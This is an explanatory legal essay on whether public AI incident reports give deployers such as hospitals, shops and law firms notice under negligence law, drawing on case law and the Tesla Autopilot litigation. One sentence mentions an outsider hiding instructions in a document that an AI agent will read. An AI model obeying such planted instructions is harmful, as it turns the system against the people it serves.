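# AI incident reports and the standard of care: when public records put deployers on notice

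## Negligence, notice and incident reports: the basic ideas

An AI incident report describes an event in which an AI system caused harm or was suspected of causing it. Regulators, charities and researchers collect these reports, and anyone can read some of the collections online. Negligence is the branch of civil law under which a person who carelessly injures someone else must pay for the injury. For example, a hospital might use an AI tool to write up consultations. The tool adds a drug dose that no doctor prescribed, a nurse gives it, and the patient is harmed. Eight months earlier, another hospital had reported the same kind of error by the same tool, and the report had been in a public database since then, but nobody at the first hospital had read it. The question in a negligence claim would be whether they should have known about the problem.

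The same question arises when a shop's chatbot tells a customer that two cleaning products are safe to mix, or when a law firm's AI research assistant invents a precedent. The answer depends on what the law treats the organisation as knowing, which lawyers call notice, and on what a careful organisation would have done with that knowledge. The rules come mostly from court decisions and vary between countries and between US states, but the outline is much the same across the common-law world.

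### What the injured person has to prove

The legal scholar Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, divides a negligence claim into elements, all of which the injured person must show to be more likely than not:

- duty: the defendant owed it to the injured person to take care;
- breach: the defendant took less care than a reasonable person in the same position would have taken;
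- causation: the harm would not have happened without the breach, and the link between them was not too remote or unforeseeable;
- damage: the harm is of a kind that the law compensates. Injury to body or property qualifies. Lost money alone often does not, though malpractice claims against professionals are an exception, which matters to the law firm's client.

Notice bears on duty because nobody owes care to a person they could not reasonably foresee injuring, as Lord Justice Denning explained in the England and Wales Court of Appeal's *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954). Defendants seldom contest duty. Choi observes that modern courts define it broadly, as a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks. Using an AI system does not create a special duty either. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, derives the user's duty from the relationship with the person harmed, such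 as a doctor's with a patient. The hospital in the example clearly owes its patient a duty of care, so the main dispute will be about breach.

To decide whether a hospital breached its duty, a court considers what a reasonable hospital would have anticipated. The West Virginia Judiciary (2023) repeats a test from a 1988 decision. The test is whether an ordinary person in the defendant's position, "knowing what he knew or should have known", would have anticipated harm of the general kind that occurred. Because the test includes what the defendant "should have known", a report can count against the hospital even if nobody there read it.

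The phrase "general kind" means that the harm can be foreseeable even if the way it happens is not. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) illustrates this with a 1949 American case. A company had a young man clean coin-operated machines with gasoline in a room with a lit heater. A rat ran out of one machine with its fur soaked, caught fire at the heater and ran back inside, causing the machine to explode. Nobody could have foreseen the rat, but an explosion was to be expected from using gasoline near a flame, and the court held the company liable.

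Rane and Herbosch both use this reasoning against the defence that AI is too unpredictable for anyone to foresee its errors. The hospital can know that a tool which writes doses will sometimes write a wrong one, even if it cannot know which. Herbosch assumes that present systems fail in readily identifiable ways because they do specific tasks, and accepts that the argument may weaken as systems become more autonomous. General-purpose agents already fit that assumption less well, so a record of what has gone wrong with them may be the best guide to the kinds of harm a careful user should expect.

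Negligence also requires that the carelessness caused the injury. Suppose a careful hospital would have responded to the report by having doctors spot-check one note in fifty, and the spot-check would probably have missed this dose. Then the hospital's failure to read the report, however careless, did not cause the injury.

### Actual notice, constructive notice and the duty to inquire

Actual notice is what the defendant actually knew. A familiar example is *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), an English case in Open Casebook's *The Modern Negligence Standard*. A landowner built a hayrick near his neighbour's cottages, and for five weeks people repeatedly warned him that it might catch fire. He had insured his stock and replied that he would chance it. The hay ignited and the cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that he had acted honestly to the best of his own judgment, but the judges held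 him to the caution of a person of ordinary prudence. A hospital also has actual notice if its own nurses have complained about the tool or the supplier has emailed a warning.

Constructive notice is knowledge that the law attributes to a defendant who lacked it but would have had it with reasonable care. In *Gordon v American Museum of Natural History* (1986), a visitor slipped on the museum's front steps and, as he fell, noticed a piece of white waxy paper beside his foot. No evidence suggested that the museum's staff knew about it. The New York Court of Appeals held that constructive notice required a defect to be visible and apparent and to have existed long enough for staff to find and remove it. Nobody had seen the paper before the fall, and the visitor did not describe any dirt or wear that might have suggested it had been there for some time. The court overturned the jury's verdict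 in his favor.

The duty to inquire applies to people who have reason to suspect a fact but do not know it. A landlord who smells gas in a stairwell does not know that a pipe is leaking, but a sensible landlord would check, and one who ignores the smell cannot plead ignorance of the leak. Section 19 of FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* gives a general version of the rule, under which a person who knows enough to make a prudent person inquire about a fact has constructive notice of that fact if the inquiry might have revealed it. The terminology is not settled, and FindLaw's legal dictionary classes this "inquiry notice" as a form of actual notice. For a deployer of AI, the warning might be a run of odd outputs or a news story about the tool, and the inquiry might be a search of an incident database. Liability is probably easier to establish this way than by claiming that every user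 of AI should be reading such databases all the time.

The museum case also makes it harder to rely on a database. The New York Court of Appeals held that being generally aware that litter might be present was not notice of the particular piece of paper. By analogy, knowing that AI tools make mistakes would not be notice that this tool adds doses. This is in tension with the flaming rat case, where the general kind of danger was enough.

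The museum case went to the jury only on the question of notice. In a suit against the retailer Target, a federal appeals court restated the New York rule that a claimant may show either that the defendant created the dangerous condition or that it knew, or should have known, of it (the opinion is on FindLaw). A hospital that chooses an AI tool and puts it on the wards looks more like a defendant that created a risk than one that failed to clean up after a stranger, although it will reply that the supplier made the defect. If the comparison holds, general knowledge that AI makes errors is enough to require some care, and specific reports help determine how much and what kind.

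### Land records are different

In property law, "constructive notice" has a much stricter meaning. Under Public.Law's *CA Civ Code Section 1213*, a properly recorded transfer of land gives later buyers and mortgage lenders constructive notice of its contents from the moment of filing, whether or not they look at it. The Supreme Court of California applied this rule to a planned community where restrictions on the use of the properties were on record before anyone bought one, so all the buyers had notice of the restrictions, even if their deeds did not mention them.

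Unlike a recorded deed, an entry in an incident database does not automatically count as notice in ordinary negligence law. A land buyer has one parcel to look up in an official index and knows that the law expects the search. A hospital looking for reports of uneven accuracy would have to search several collections that use different terms and may list the product under a name that has since changed. The injured patient therefore has to persuade a court that a reasonable hospital would have looked, found the report and seen that it applied.

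### Weighing precautions against risk

Suppose the hospital did have notice. What it then had to do depends on the cost of doing it, and American courts often express this through a comparison that Judge Learned Hand set out in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). The barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour in January 1944, drifted against a tanker whose propeller holed it, and sank with its cargo of flour. The bargee, the man in charge of it, had been away for twenty-one hours. Had he been aboard he could have called on two nearby tugs, which had pumps able to keep the barge afloat. Hand made the owner's duty depend on the probability that the barge would break away, the gravity of the resulting injury and the burden of adequate precautions. A precaution is due when its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss:

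B < P × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the loss if the harm occurs.

Hand added that the danger varies with time and place, and is greater if a storm threatens. An incident report works like a storm warning. It raises the reasonable estimate of P, even though the hospital's tool is no worse than it was the day before, so a check that did not seem worth a doctor's time may now be worth it. A report can also change the other two terms by revealing that the injuries are more serious than anyone thought or that a cheap fix exists. Putting numbers into the comparison is much harder, because a count of failures rarely comes with a count of uses.

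The 1954 decision of the England and Wales Court of Appeal depended almost wholly on P, the probability of harm, though the judges did not use Hand's terms. Two men went into a Chesterfield hospital for minor operations on the same day in October 1947 and were left paralysed from the waist down. The hospital kept its glass ampoules of spinal anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant, which had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. A strong dye in the phenol would have exposed the leak, and the anaesthetist could have had it added just by asking a nurse. The burden of the precaution (B) was therefore close to nothing, and the loss (L) was catastrophic. The men still lost their case, because competent anaesthetists in 1947 did not know that phenol could get through invisible cracks.

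Some other hospitals already used a dye, and American publications had mentioned colouring, but the judges did not think this made the anaesthetist negligent. A leading textbook described the danger in 1951. "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles," Denning said, adding that hospitals which kept up the practice after the textbook's warning could not complain if a court found them negligent. One publication could therefore make the same practice negligent, but it was a standard work addressed to the people who used the technique, and so much stronger notice than a single entry in a database.

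### What a "higher" standard of care usually means

When people say that incident reports raise the standard of care, they usually mean that the same test of reasonableness now applies to a better-known hazard. In *Stewart v. Motts* (1995), a man burned when a car backfired after he had poured gasoline into its carburettor argued that the jury should have heard about a "high degree of care" for dangerous substances. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that the only standard is reasonable care, which requires more care as the danger grows. It rejected the suggestion in an earlier handgun case that "extraordinary care" was a separate standard. New Mexico juries receive a similar instruction, reproduced in NMOneSource's *Ordinary care*, and Herbosch likewise takes the view that using AI does not in itself raise the standard of diligence.

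A legislature can also set the standard through a specific rule, so that breaking the rule counts as proof of negligence. Choi explains that courts generally judge doctors and lawyers by the customary practice of their profession, whereas an ordinary business can follow its whole industry and still be negligent if the industry lags behind. An incident report might therefore count against the shop sooner than against a doctor, whose colleagues may not yet have changed their practice.

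More warnings do not always produce more care. People who repeatedly override alerts stop noticing the ones that matter, and Herbosch argues for slightly relaxing the standard of care for those whose work supervising AI is repetitive and routine. Giving up the tool can also be the wrong response. Herbosch suggests that where AI under proper oversight does better than people, failing to use it may itself be negligent. In the Hand formula, the burden of precaution (B) includes the benefits a hospital loses by switching the tool off.

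### Developers and deployers

A developer is an organisation that builds an AI system or model. A deployer is an organisation or professional that uses one in its own work or services. The hospital, the shop and the law firm are deployers. A firm that builds a chatbot for its own customers is both a developer and a deployer.

The developer is usually better placed than the deployer to learn of a failure. It has its test results and may receive logs and complaints from hundreds of customers, so it can spot an error that each customer sees only once. The hospital knows only about its own patients and what others publish or choose to tell it. Herbosch therefore expects developers to keep accurate performance logs and to tell deployers plainly that the system can err and how to use it reliably.

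The developer and the hospital also have different ways to fix a problem. A developer can retrain the model, limit what it does without human approval, or send a correction to every customer. The hospital usually cannot alter the model, but it can pick another tool, confine this one to safer tasks, have a doctor read each note, or switch it off. According to Herbosch, a deployer's negligence lies in choosing an unsuitable system or supervising it badly. Where nobody can supervise individual outputs, it lies in the decision to rely on the system at all. That decision includes continuing to rely on the system after adopting it, so a report that appears a year after the hospital signed the contract still matters.

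### Where the reports are kept

What a deployer could have learned also depends on who holds the report and who may read it. Charities or researchers run open databases, such as the AI Incident Database, and draw largely on news coverage and voluntary submissions. Anyone can search these databases, but a court may doubt that a busy clinic or a corner shop would have heard of them.

Regulators keep their own databases, and the law often requires reports to them. The US Food and Drug Administration runs MAUDE, a public database of reports about medical devices, and FAERS, which holds reports about suspected drug reactions. A hospital already deals with the agency, so it is easier to argue that the hospital should check the agency's records than that it should follow a volunteer project. A law firm that uses an AI research assistant has no obvious equivalent database to check.

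Confidential filings go to an agency or a safety organisation that does not release them to the public. A deployer can hardly have constructive notice of a document it had no means of reading. The organisation that wrote the filing, however, has actual notice of the events it described. The injured person must then prove that knowledge in court, either by obtaining the filing or through other evidence.

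## When earlier harm to others counts as notice: appellate rulings

Courts have often decided whether a defendant should have recognized a risk because other people had already been harmed. The leading cases concern robberies, surgical accidents, asbestos and stolen data, and judges have applied different tests to landowners, professionals, employers and manufacturers. The outcome of a case against a hospital or shop that uses AI may well depend on which of these tests the court applies.

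### Landowners and earlier crimes

The most detailed rules come from cases in which people sued a landlord or shop after a criminal attacked them on its property. Normally nobody has a duty to protect someone else from a criminal, but landowners do if they know, or have reason to know, of an unreasonable and foreseeable risk of crime. Claimants usually try to prove this with evidence of earlier crimes.

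The Texas Supreme Court set out its test in *Timberwalk Apartments, Partners, Inc. v. Cain* (1998; the opinion is on FindLaw). An intruder had raped Tammie Cain in her Houston apartment at about three in the morning, and she sued the owners and managers of the complex for poor security. The judges named five factors:

- proximity: whether earlier crimes happened on the property or very close to it;
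- recency: how long ago they happened;
- frequency: how many there were in a given period;
- similarity: whether they were enough like this crime to warn of the specific danger, though they need not be identical;
- publicity: whether the owner knew about them, or should have because they were widely publicised.

A court weighs the factors together, so a few earlier crimes may be enough if they closely resemble the one in the lawsuit.

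Cain had very little evidence on any of them. A manager who had worked at the complex for over a decade had never heard of another sexual assault there, and the only serious crimes on record were the burglary of one car and the theft of another. Police had received eleven calls about sexual assaults within a mile in the previous year, but incident reports showed a crime in only one case. Six assault-type crimes had occurred at neighbouring complexes, but nothing suggested that the media had covered them or that the owners could have known about them. The court held that the owners had no duty to provide extra security.

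Publicity is the most important factor for incident records. The judges said that property owners have no duty to inspect criminal records regularly, although they can be expected to know about widely publicized crimes. An AI incident database entry that nobody has mentioned to the deployer looks much more like a criminal record than a widely publicized crime. The judges did not explain why owners need not check the records. If the reason was the effort involved, it applies less to records that are free, online and searchable by product name.

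Proximity is harder to apply to AI. The court observed that several crimes at one cash machine do not make a crime likely at every machine the bank owns, because the danger depends on the neighbourhood. But two hospitals that run the same version of the same AI tool share the source of the danger even if they are far apart. For AI, a "nearby" incident should probably mean one involving the same product, in a similar version, doing similar work.

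Ten years later the court had to decide how much earlier crime was enough to count as notice. Luis Gutierrez was leaving a cinema at a San Antonio shopping mall after midnight in February 2002 when someone in a ski mask shot him dead. A jury awarded his family more than $5 million against the company that managed the mall. People had reported 227 crimes there in two years, and the company knew about the violent ones. Justice Willett's majority opinion in *Trammell Crow Central Texas, Ltd. v. Gutierrez* (2008) set aside the thefts, vandalism and simple assaults as irrelevant to a murder, which left ten robberies to consider.

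Willett found these crimes too infrequent, at one violent crime every sixty-nine days. The court had earlier held a rape foreseeable in an area that had a violent crime every four days. The company's expert also calculated that the odds against being a victim of violent crime at the mall on a given day were about 1.6 million to 1, compared with about 45,000 to 1 for a resident of San Antonio. The family objected that this comparison ignored how people move around a city. (A shopper is also at a mall for only an hour or two, which may explain part of the gap.) Willett accepted that such figures were imperfect and that no single ratio could settle the question, but still gave them weight. Most AI incident records would not support even this rough comparison.

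Willett also thought the robberies were too different from the murder. None of the robbers had fired a gun or seriously injured anyone, and most had demanded property first, while Gutierrez's killer opened fire from behind without a word. The majority held that the murder was unforeseeable, and the family lost its award.

Other judges looked at the same ten robberies and disagreed. In the lower court, Justice Marion (2006) had upheld the verdict in *Trammell Crow Central Texas, Ltd. v. Gutierrez*, reasoning that an armed person who sets out to steal may end up shooting. In a separate opinion, four of the nine judges of the Texas Supreme Court also considered a robbery and murder foreseeable, although they agreed that the company should win. The underlying disagreement was about how broadly to describe the danger. Armed robbers had threatened people at this mall before, but no gunman had shot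 a customer without warning. The same problem would arise with the invented drug dose at the hospital. There may be dozens of earlier reports if the danger is "the tool writes things that nobody said", but none if it is "the tool invents doses of this drug".

A federal appeals court applying Texas law took a more practical approach to similarity in *Jenkins v. C.R.E.S. Management, L.L.C.* (Owen, 2016), where a gunman had shot a man who opened his apartment door. The trial judge refused to consider fourteen apartment burglaries in the complex over the previous year, reasoning that burglary is a property crime and a shooting is a violent one. Judge Owen held that this was a mistake because a burglar who finds someone at home may attack them. Together with seven aggravated assaults, a sexual assault and an earlier shooting, the burglaries were enough to send the question of foreseeability to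 trial.

This suggests comparing incidents by how the harm occurs rather than by how the report labels them. Suppose an earlier report described the AI tool leaving an allergy out of a patient's notes. That error is different from adding a dose, but both reach the patient through a note that no doctor checked, so the allergy report would be fair warning of the dose error.

### A looser test, and a legislature's reply

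Some other states do not use a fixed list. Georgia's courts consider the "totality of the circumstances", as Justice Bethel (2023) explained in *Welch v. Pappas Restaurants, Inc. (Two Cases)*, which also decided a case against the pharmacy chain CVS. A robber had shot James Carmichael in a CVS parking lot. Since CVS had removed its security guard, there had been two armed robberies of employees inside the store and one robbery of a customer in the lot. Employees considered the lot unsafe, and female staff regularly had an escort to their cars. Staff had repeatedly asked the corporate office for guards, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *CVS Pharmacy, LLC v. Carmichael*. The jury awarded $42.75 million.

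CVS argued that the earlier robberies were different because two had happened indoors and nobody had fired a gun. Bethel held that a jury could still treat them as warnings, because all three were confrontational attacks on people. Similar earlier crimes are often among the best evidence of foreseeability, but a claimant does not strictly need any. Three robberies in about two years were enough in Georgia, while ten were not enough in Texas. The cases differed both in their facts and in who decided foreseeability. Georgia usually leaves it to the jury, whereas the Texas judges treated it as part of a question of law for themselves.

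Even Georgia's looser test did not require owners to search for earlier crimes. The court in Bethel cited a 1995 decision in which a bank that knew of no crime on its premises had no duty to check police files for any. The two states differ on how much a known incident proves, but neither requires owners to search official records routinely.

Georgia's legislature thought the courts had gone too far and changed the law in April 2025. Under *SB 68*, earlier incidents make a crime foreseeable only if the property owner actually knew of them, and incidents off the property count only if they happened on adjoining property or within 500 yards. An owner who never asks about local crime is now in a better legal position than one who does. The statute also lets a court consider similar wrongdoing by the same attacker at any distance, if the owner actually knew of it and knew or should have known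 that the attacker would be on the property. The statute concerns wrongdoing by people, not software errors, but this provision supports the point that proximity matters less when the earlier harm came from the same source.

Deployers should not rely too heavily on the landowner cases. Courts are so careful about imposing a duty on landowners partly because someone else committed the crime and a landowner ordinarily need not prevent it. A hospital, by contrast, chose the AI tool and used it on its patients. Its position is closest to the landowner's when an outsider exploits the system, for example by hiding instructions in a document that an AI agent will read.

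### Professionals and the literature of their field

Professional negligence cases depend on what competent colleagues knew at the time, which is why the two paralysed men lost in *Roe v Minister of Health*. The England and Wales Court of Appeal said their accident first revealed the danger. The first people injured by an unknown hazard will usually lose for the same reason, even though their injuries put everyone else on notice.

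The anaesthetist had also been trying to make patients safer. He stored the ampoules in disinfectant because needles were picking up infections from the glass, but this exposed patients to a danger he did not know about. Many deployers will similarly say that they adopted AI to reduce human error and did not know of the danger it introduced. Lord Justice Denning warned that if hospitals had to pay for everything that went wrong, doctors would think more of their own safety than of their patients' good. That is a much stronger reason to excuse the first accident than the fifth.

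In *Crawford v Board of Governors of Charing Cross Hospital* (1953), a patient's arm was left paralysed after an anaesthetist kept it in a certain position during an operation. An article in *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, had described this risk six months earlier. The Court of Appeal rejected the patient's claim because doctors cannot be expected to read every article in the medical press. The judges said that missing one article may be excusable, but disregarding a series of warnings could well be evidence of negligence.

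*Crawford* is probably the best precedent for a deployer that missed a single database entry. An article in *The Lancet* was not enough to put the doctors on notice, so one volunteer's summary of a news story can hardly be enough. The case also shows that a series of warnings would change the result, and ten reports of the same fault, or one report followed by a letter from the supplier, would look like such a series. The doctors' excuse in 1953 was the volume of reading, but a hospital that can search for the name of its own AI tool has much less to read. Some hazards are now so well known that notice does not depend on a search. For example, after so many court sanctions for fabricated citations, a lawyer can hardly claim not to know that chatbots invent precedents.

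### Employers and growing knowledge

English judges have expected more initiative from employers. In *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968), a toolsetter died of scrotal cancer after years of leaning over oily machines in oil-soaked clothes. The factory's doctor knew that oil could cause it but had not warned the men or arranged regular examinations. Mr Justice Swanwick held the employer liable, and later judges have often repeated his summary of the duty. An employer may follow a recognised practice that has long worked without mishap, unless common sense or newer knowledge shows that it is bad. Where knowledge is developing, the employer must keep reasonably up to date and not be too slow to act. An employer who knows more than most about a risk may have to take more precautions than most.

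Awkwardly, the last of these rules may require a hospital whose safety officer reads AI incident reports every week to act sooner than other hospitals, because it knows things they don't. The rule about keeping up to date limits the advantage of staying ignorant, since a hospital can be negligent for falling behind. Georgia's new statute has no comparable rule for an owner who avoids learning of earlier incidents.

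*Thompson v Smiths Shiprepairers* (1984) shows how a judge can date when knowledge becomes general. Shipyard workers in the north-east of England had gone deaf from decades of noise. Everyone in the trade knew that shipyards damaged hearing, but employers had long treated it as an unavoidable part of the job. Mr Justice Mustill decided that the employers became negligent in 1963, when the Ministry of Labour published a pamphlet called *Noise and the Worker*, and made them pay only for hearing lost after that date. He chose the date by considering how long a reasonable employer would need to recognise the problem, find suitable ear protection and persuade the men to wear it.

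*Stokes* and *Thompson* were trial judgments, but the UK Supreme Court drew on them in a 2011 case about deafness in the knitting industry. Mustill's method would suit AI well. A regulator's notice to every user of a product would be a natural starting point, as the pamphlet was. The time allowed to act should depend on the remedy, and would often be much shorter than in a shipyard. A hospital can switch off automatic dose entry in an afternoon, although replacing the tool might take months.

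In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit rejected the kind of defence a deployer would be making if it argued that nobody else in the industry checked incident reports either. Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when a storm sank the barges. Neither tug had a working radio that could pick up the government's weather forecasts, which would have led a careful master to take shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios to their crews at the time, but Judge Learned Hand, who later wrote the *Carroll Towing* opinion, still held these owners responsible. He reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device, and that courts decide what reasonable care requires.

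The case is unusually close to the AI question because the tugs had no means of receiving public warnings. A hospital with no way of learning about faults in its AI tool is in a similar position, and the same failing at other hospitals is no defense. The comparison is weaker in that the forecasts came at regular times from a single official source and concerned the weather the tugs were about to meet, whereas AI incident reports are scattered, uneven and often about something else. A court would therefore need evidence that checking them would have helped. The argument is also weaker against doctors and lawyers because, as Choi describes, courts defer to professional custom.

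### Manufacturers and the knowledge of experts

Courts expect manufacturers to know the most about a product's dangers. Clarence Borel installed asbestos insulation in Texas from 1936 to 1969, developed asbestosis and mesothelioma, and sued the insulation's manufacturers for failing to warn him. They argued that they could not have foreseen the danger to insulation workers. In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit upheld a verdict against them. The court held manufacturers to the knowledge and skill of an expert. A manufacturer must test its product and keep up with scientific discoveries about it, and is presumed to know what those discoveries reveal. Studies of other asbestos workers had been appearing since the 1930s, so the manufacturers had notice whether or not anyone there had read them.

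Under the EU's 1985 directive on product liability, by contrast, an injured person did not have to prove carelessness, and knowledge mattered only as a defence. A producer could avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge when it supplied the product did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The United Kingdom's version of the defence referred to what a producer of similar products might be expected to discover. The European Commission objected that this turned an objective test into one about ordinary producers' behaviour.

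The Court of Justice dismissed the complaint in *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-300/95, 1997), but it interpreted the defence strictly. Producers are judged against the most advanced knowledge in existence, not just what their own industry usually knows. The only limit is that the knowledge must have been accessible when the producer put the product into circulation. The court's adviser, Advocate General Tesauro, gave the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes in a Chinese journal that does not circulate outside the region. It would be unfair to blame a European producer for missing that study, but the same reasoning would not apply to an American study in an English-language journal.

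By that test, a report in a free English-language database is accessible, unlike a confidential filing with a regulator. It is less certain whether the report amounts to scientific and technical knowledge. One unverified story about a chatbot may only give the developer a reason to investigate. But if the developer could have reproduced the fault in an hour once it knew where to look, it would have trouble proving that nobody could have discovered the defect.

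The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, brings software, including AI, clearly within this system. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. It also requires a manufacturer that keeps control of a product after selling it, for instance by supplying updates, to show that the defect remained undiscoverable during that time as well. A developer that updates its model every month therefore cannot rely on what people knew at launch. The directive mainly targets manufacturers and others in the supply chain, and a hospital does not become liable under it just by using an AI tool. But a business that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, can count as a manufacturer.

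### Companies that hold personal data

A more recent comparison is a data breach case against The Paradies Shops, which runs shops and restaurants in airports. In October 2020, criminals obtained employees' Social Security numbers in a ransomware attack on the company. Carlos Ramirez had left his employer before Paradies acquired it. After the attack, someone used his details to claim unemployment benefits, and he sued Paradies for negligence. The trial judge dismissed the claim, partly because Ramirez had not alleged that Paradies knew it faced a particularly high risk of attack.

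The federal appeals court reversed that part of the decision. In *Ramirez v. The Paradies Shops, LLC*, Judge Covington (2023) inferred that a company of Paradies's size and sophistication could have foreseen an attack. Paradies had over $1 billion in sales, more than 10,000 employees and the records of some 76,000 current and former staff, and Ramirez had alleged that it ignored industry warnings and advice about ransomware. Covington did not rely on any list of attacks on other companies. Ramirez did not have to describe the company's security history in detail, because a victim may know only what the company put in its notice of the breach.

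This is the most helpful of these decisions for someone injured by a large organisation's AI system. It lets a claimant start with general warnings about a kind of hazard, before obtaining internal documents. But the court had to assume that Ramirez's allegations were true, and Covington warned that the next stage might be harder for him. The reasoning also depends on the defendant's size. Covington contrasted Paradies with Georgia's statutory definition of a small business, which has 300 or fewer employees or no more than $30 million in annual receipts. A two-doctor clinic could use that contrast in its defence.

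### Should a small deployer have to know what an expert knows?

The tests differ both in what counts as notice and in how much effort they require of the defendant.

| Defendant | What counts as notice | Duty to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Landowner in Texas | Nearby, recent, frequent and similar crimes that the owner knew about or that received wide publicity | No regular search of crime records |
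| Landowner in Georgia before the 2025 law | Anything that gave the owner enough reason to expect the crime | No search of police files without some earlier knowledge of crime |
| Landowner in Georgia under the 2025 law | Similar incidents the owner actually knew about, or a specific warning of an imminent attack | None for earlier incidents |
| Professional in England | What competent colleagues knew, including from repeated warnings in the literature | Reasonable reading, but not every article |
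| Employer in England | Developing knowledge in the field, plus anything extra the employer knows | Keep reasonably up to date, with time to act |
| US business whose whole industry lags | Useful warnings that it could readily receive | May need equipment or a system to receive them |
| Manufacturer in the US (*Borel*) | What an expert in the product would know | Follow the research and test the product |
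| Manufacturer in the EU | The most advanced accessible knowledge; the maker must prove the defect was undiscoverable | No separate duty, but ignorance of accessible knowledge is no defence |
| Large holder of personal data | At the start of a case, general warnings combined with the company's size and the data it holds | Not decided |

There is a case for holding every deployer to the manufacturer's standard. A wrong dose harms a patient as badly at a small clinic as at a large hospital, and both institutions chose to use the tool. The owner of the hayrick in *Vaughan v. Menlove* could not escape liability by saying that he had done his honest best, and a clinic should not escape it by saying that it lacks technical expertise. A lower standard for small users might also encourage developers to sell them the riskiest products.

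But the expert standard makes sense for manufacturers because they have the means to meet it. An asbestos company could test its product, employ people to follow the research, and spread the cost over everything it sold. A small clinic that uses an AI product cannot examine how the model was trained or see other customers' complaints. It may use a dozen products that contain AI, and the standard would require it to become an expert in all of them.

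Searching the databases costs a small clinic about as much as a large hospital, but the benefit grows with use of the AI system. To take invented figures, suppose that the search costs $100 a month in staff time, that one note in a million contains a harmful dose error costing $500,000, and that acting on the results would prevent a tenth of those errors. A hospital that produces 100,000 notes a month would avoid $5,000 of expected harm, so it should do the search. A clinic that produces 500 would avoid only $25, less than the search would cost. If a professional body searched on behalf of forty such clinics, each clinic's share would fall to $2.50, and the search would be worth its cost.

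A fairer standard for small deployers is the one in *Stokes*, adjusted for their size. A small deployer should read what its supplier, regulator and professional body send. It should also search for known faults before using a tool where a mistake could seriously injure someone, and search again if the tool behaves oddly. A clinic that cannot do this could use the tool only for appointment letters. Once a clear warning has arrived, being small is a poor excuse for ignoring it, because reading an email takes a clinic no more effort than it takes a hospital.

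The expert standard becomes fair when a small business starts to act like a developer. A three-person company that retrains a general model on medical records and sells it to clinics as a dosing assistant has created a new product, and its customers have no better source of information about that product's faults. The company should have to test the assistant and follow reports about it, however small the company is.

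## How trial courts treat official incident databases

An injured patient who finds an earlier report about a hospital's AI tool has to persuade a judge to let the jury see it. The hospital will usually object that the report is hearsay and that the earlier incident was too different. Both objections are weaker if the patient offers the report only to show that the hospital had notice. In a lawsuit over a Tesla crash, a federal judge in Florida excluded official records of 211 other crashes, then admitted some of them a week later, during the trial, as evidence of notice.

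### Hearsay and similarity

Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that someone offers to prove that what it says is true. Courts generally exclude it because nobody can cross-examine the person who made it. If a database entry says that an AI tool in Ohio added a dose of a blood thinner to a patient's notes, and another patient suing a hospital uses the entry to prove that this happened, the entry is hearsay. It may contain a second layer of hearsay if its writer relied on a newspaper. The hearsay rule does not apply if the patient uses the entry only to show that the hospital had it and should have looked into it. The jury then does not have to decide what happened in Ohio, because a warning can give a careful person reason to check even if it later turns out to be wrong.

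US federal courts also make an exception to the hearsay rule for the factual findings of an official investigation, unless something suggests that the findings are untrustworthy. A regulator's analysis of a group of crashes may qualify, and the jury can then treat it as evidence that the crashes happened. The exception does not cover a charity's database or an unverified complaint that an agency has merely stored.

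The similarity objection is about fairness, because jurors who hear about a dozen other injuries may blame the defendant without asking what caused this one. Federal courts in Florida therefore admit evidence of an earlier accident only if the accident was substantially similar and recent enough, and if its value as evidence outweighs the risk of prejudice. An accident offered to prove that a product is dangerous has to match closely, but one offered to show notice only has to be similar enough to have alerted the defendant to the danger.

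A federal appeals court applied the looser test to drug reports in *Benedi v. McNeil-P.P.C.* (1995). Antonio Benedi, who regularly drank wine with dinner, took Tylenol for several days when he was ill, and his liver failed. At trial he used reports of other people with liver damage after combining the drug with alcohol, and the appeals court held that the jury could consider the reports as evidence that the manufacturer had notice. The same reasoning should apply to MAUDE reports about medical devices, although their quality varies widely.

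When a court admits incident reports only to show notice, the claimant cannot also use them to prove that the product was defective or that it caused the injury. The claimant needs other evidence for both.

### The crash in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road, a rural two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. He was using Autopilot, which steers within a lane and controls speed but requires the driver's full attention. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to pick it up. The car went through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured. The car had detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian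 but did not sound a warning or brake, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla. By trial, their two remaining claims were that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had not warned drivers adequately. Neither was a negligence claim, but what Tesla knew still mattered, especially for punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate the victim. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot let drivers stop paying attention and could be used on roads it was not designed for, and that earlier crashes should have alerted Tesla to both problems.

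### Eight facts about each earlier crash

Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to exclude evidence of any crash other than the one at issue. In the *Omnibus Order on Parties' Motions in Limine*, she said she did not know enough about the other crashes to decide and told the claimants to supply eight facts about each. Her list would need little change for a lawsuit about the hospital's AI tool.

| What the judge asked for | A possible equivalent for the hospital's tool |
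|---|---|
| Year and model of the car | Product and version |
| Date of the crash | Date of the error |
| Differences between that car's Autopilot and McGee's | Differences in settings or in the underlying AI model |
| Whether Autopilot was on | Whether the tool or a person wrote the wrong text |
| Type of collision | Type of error, such as an added dose or a missing allergy |
| The alleged defect | The alleged fault in the tool |
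| A basis for admitting the crash that was not hearsay | A witness, an official finding or the supplier's own admission |
| Anything else relevant to similarity | How staff checked the note before using it |

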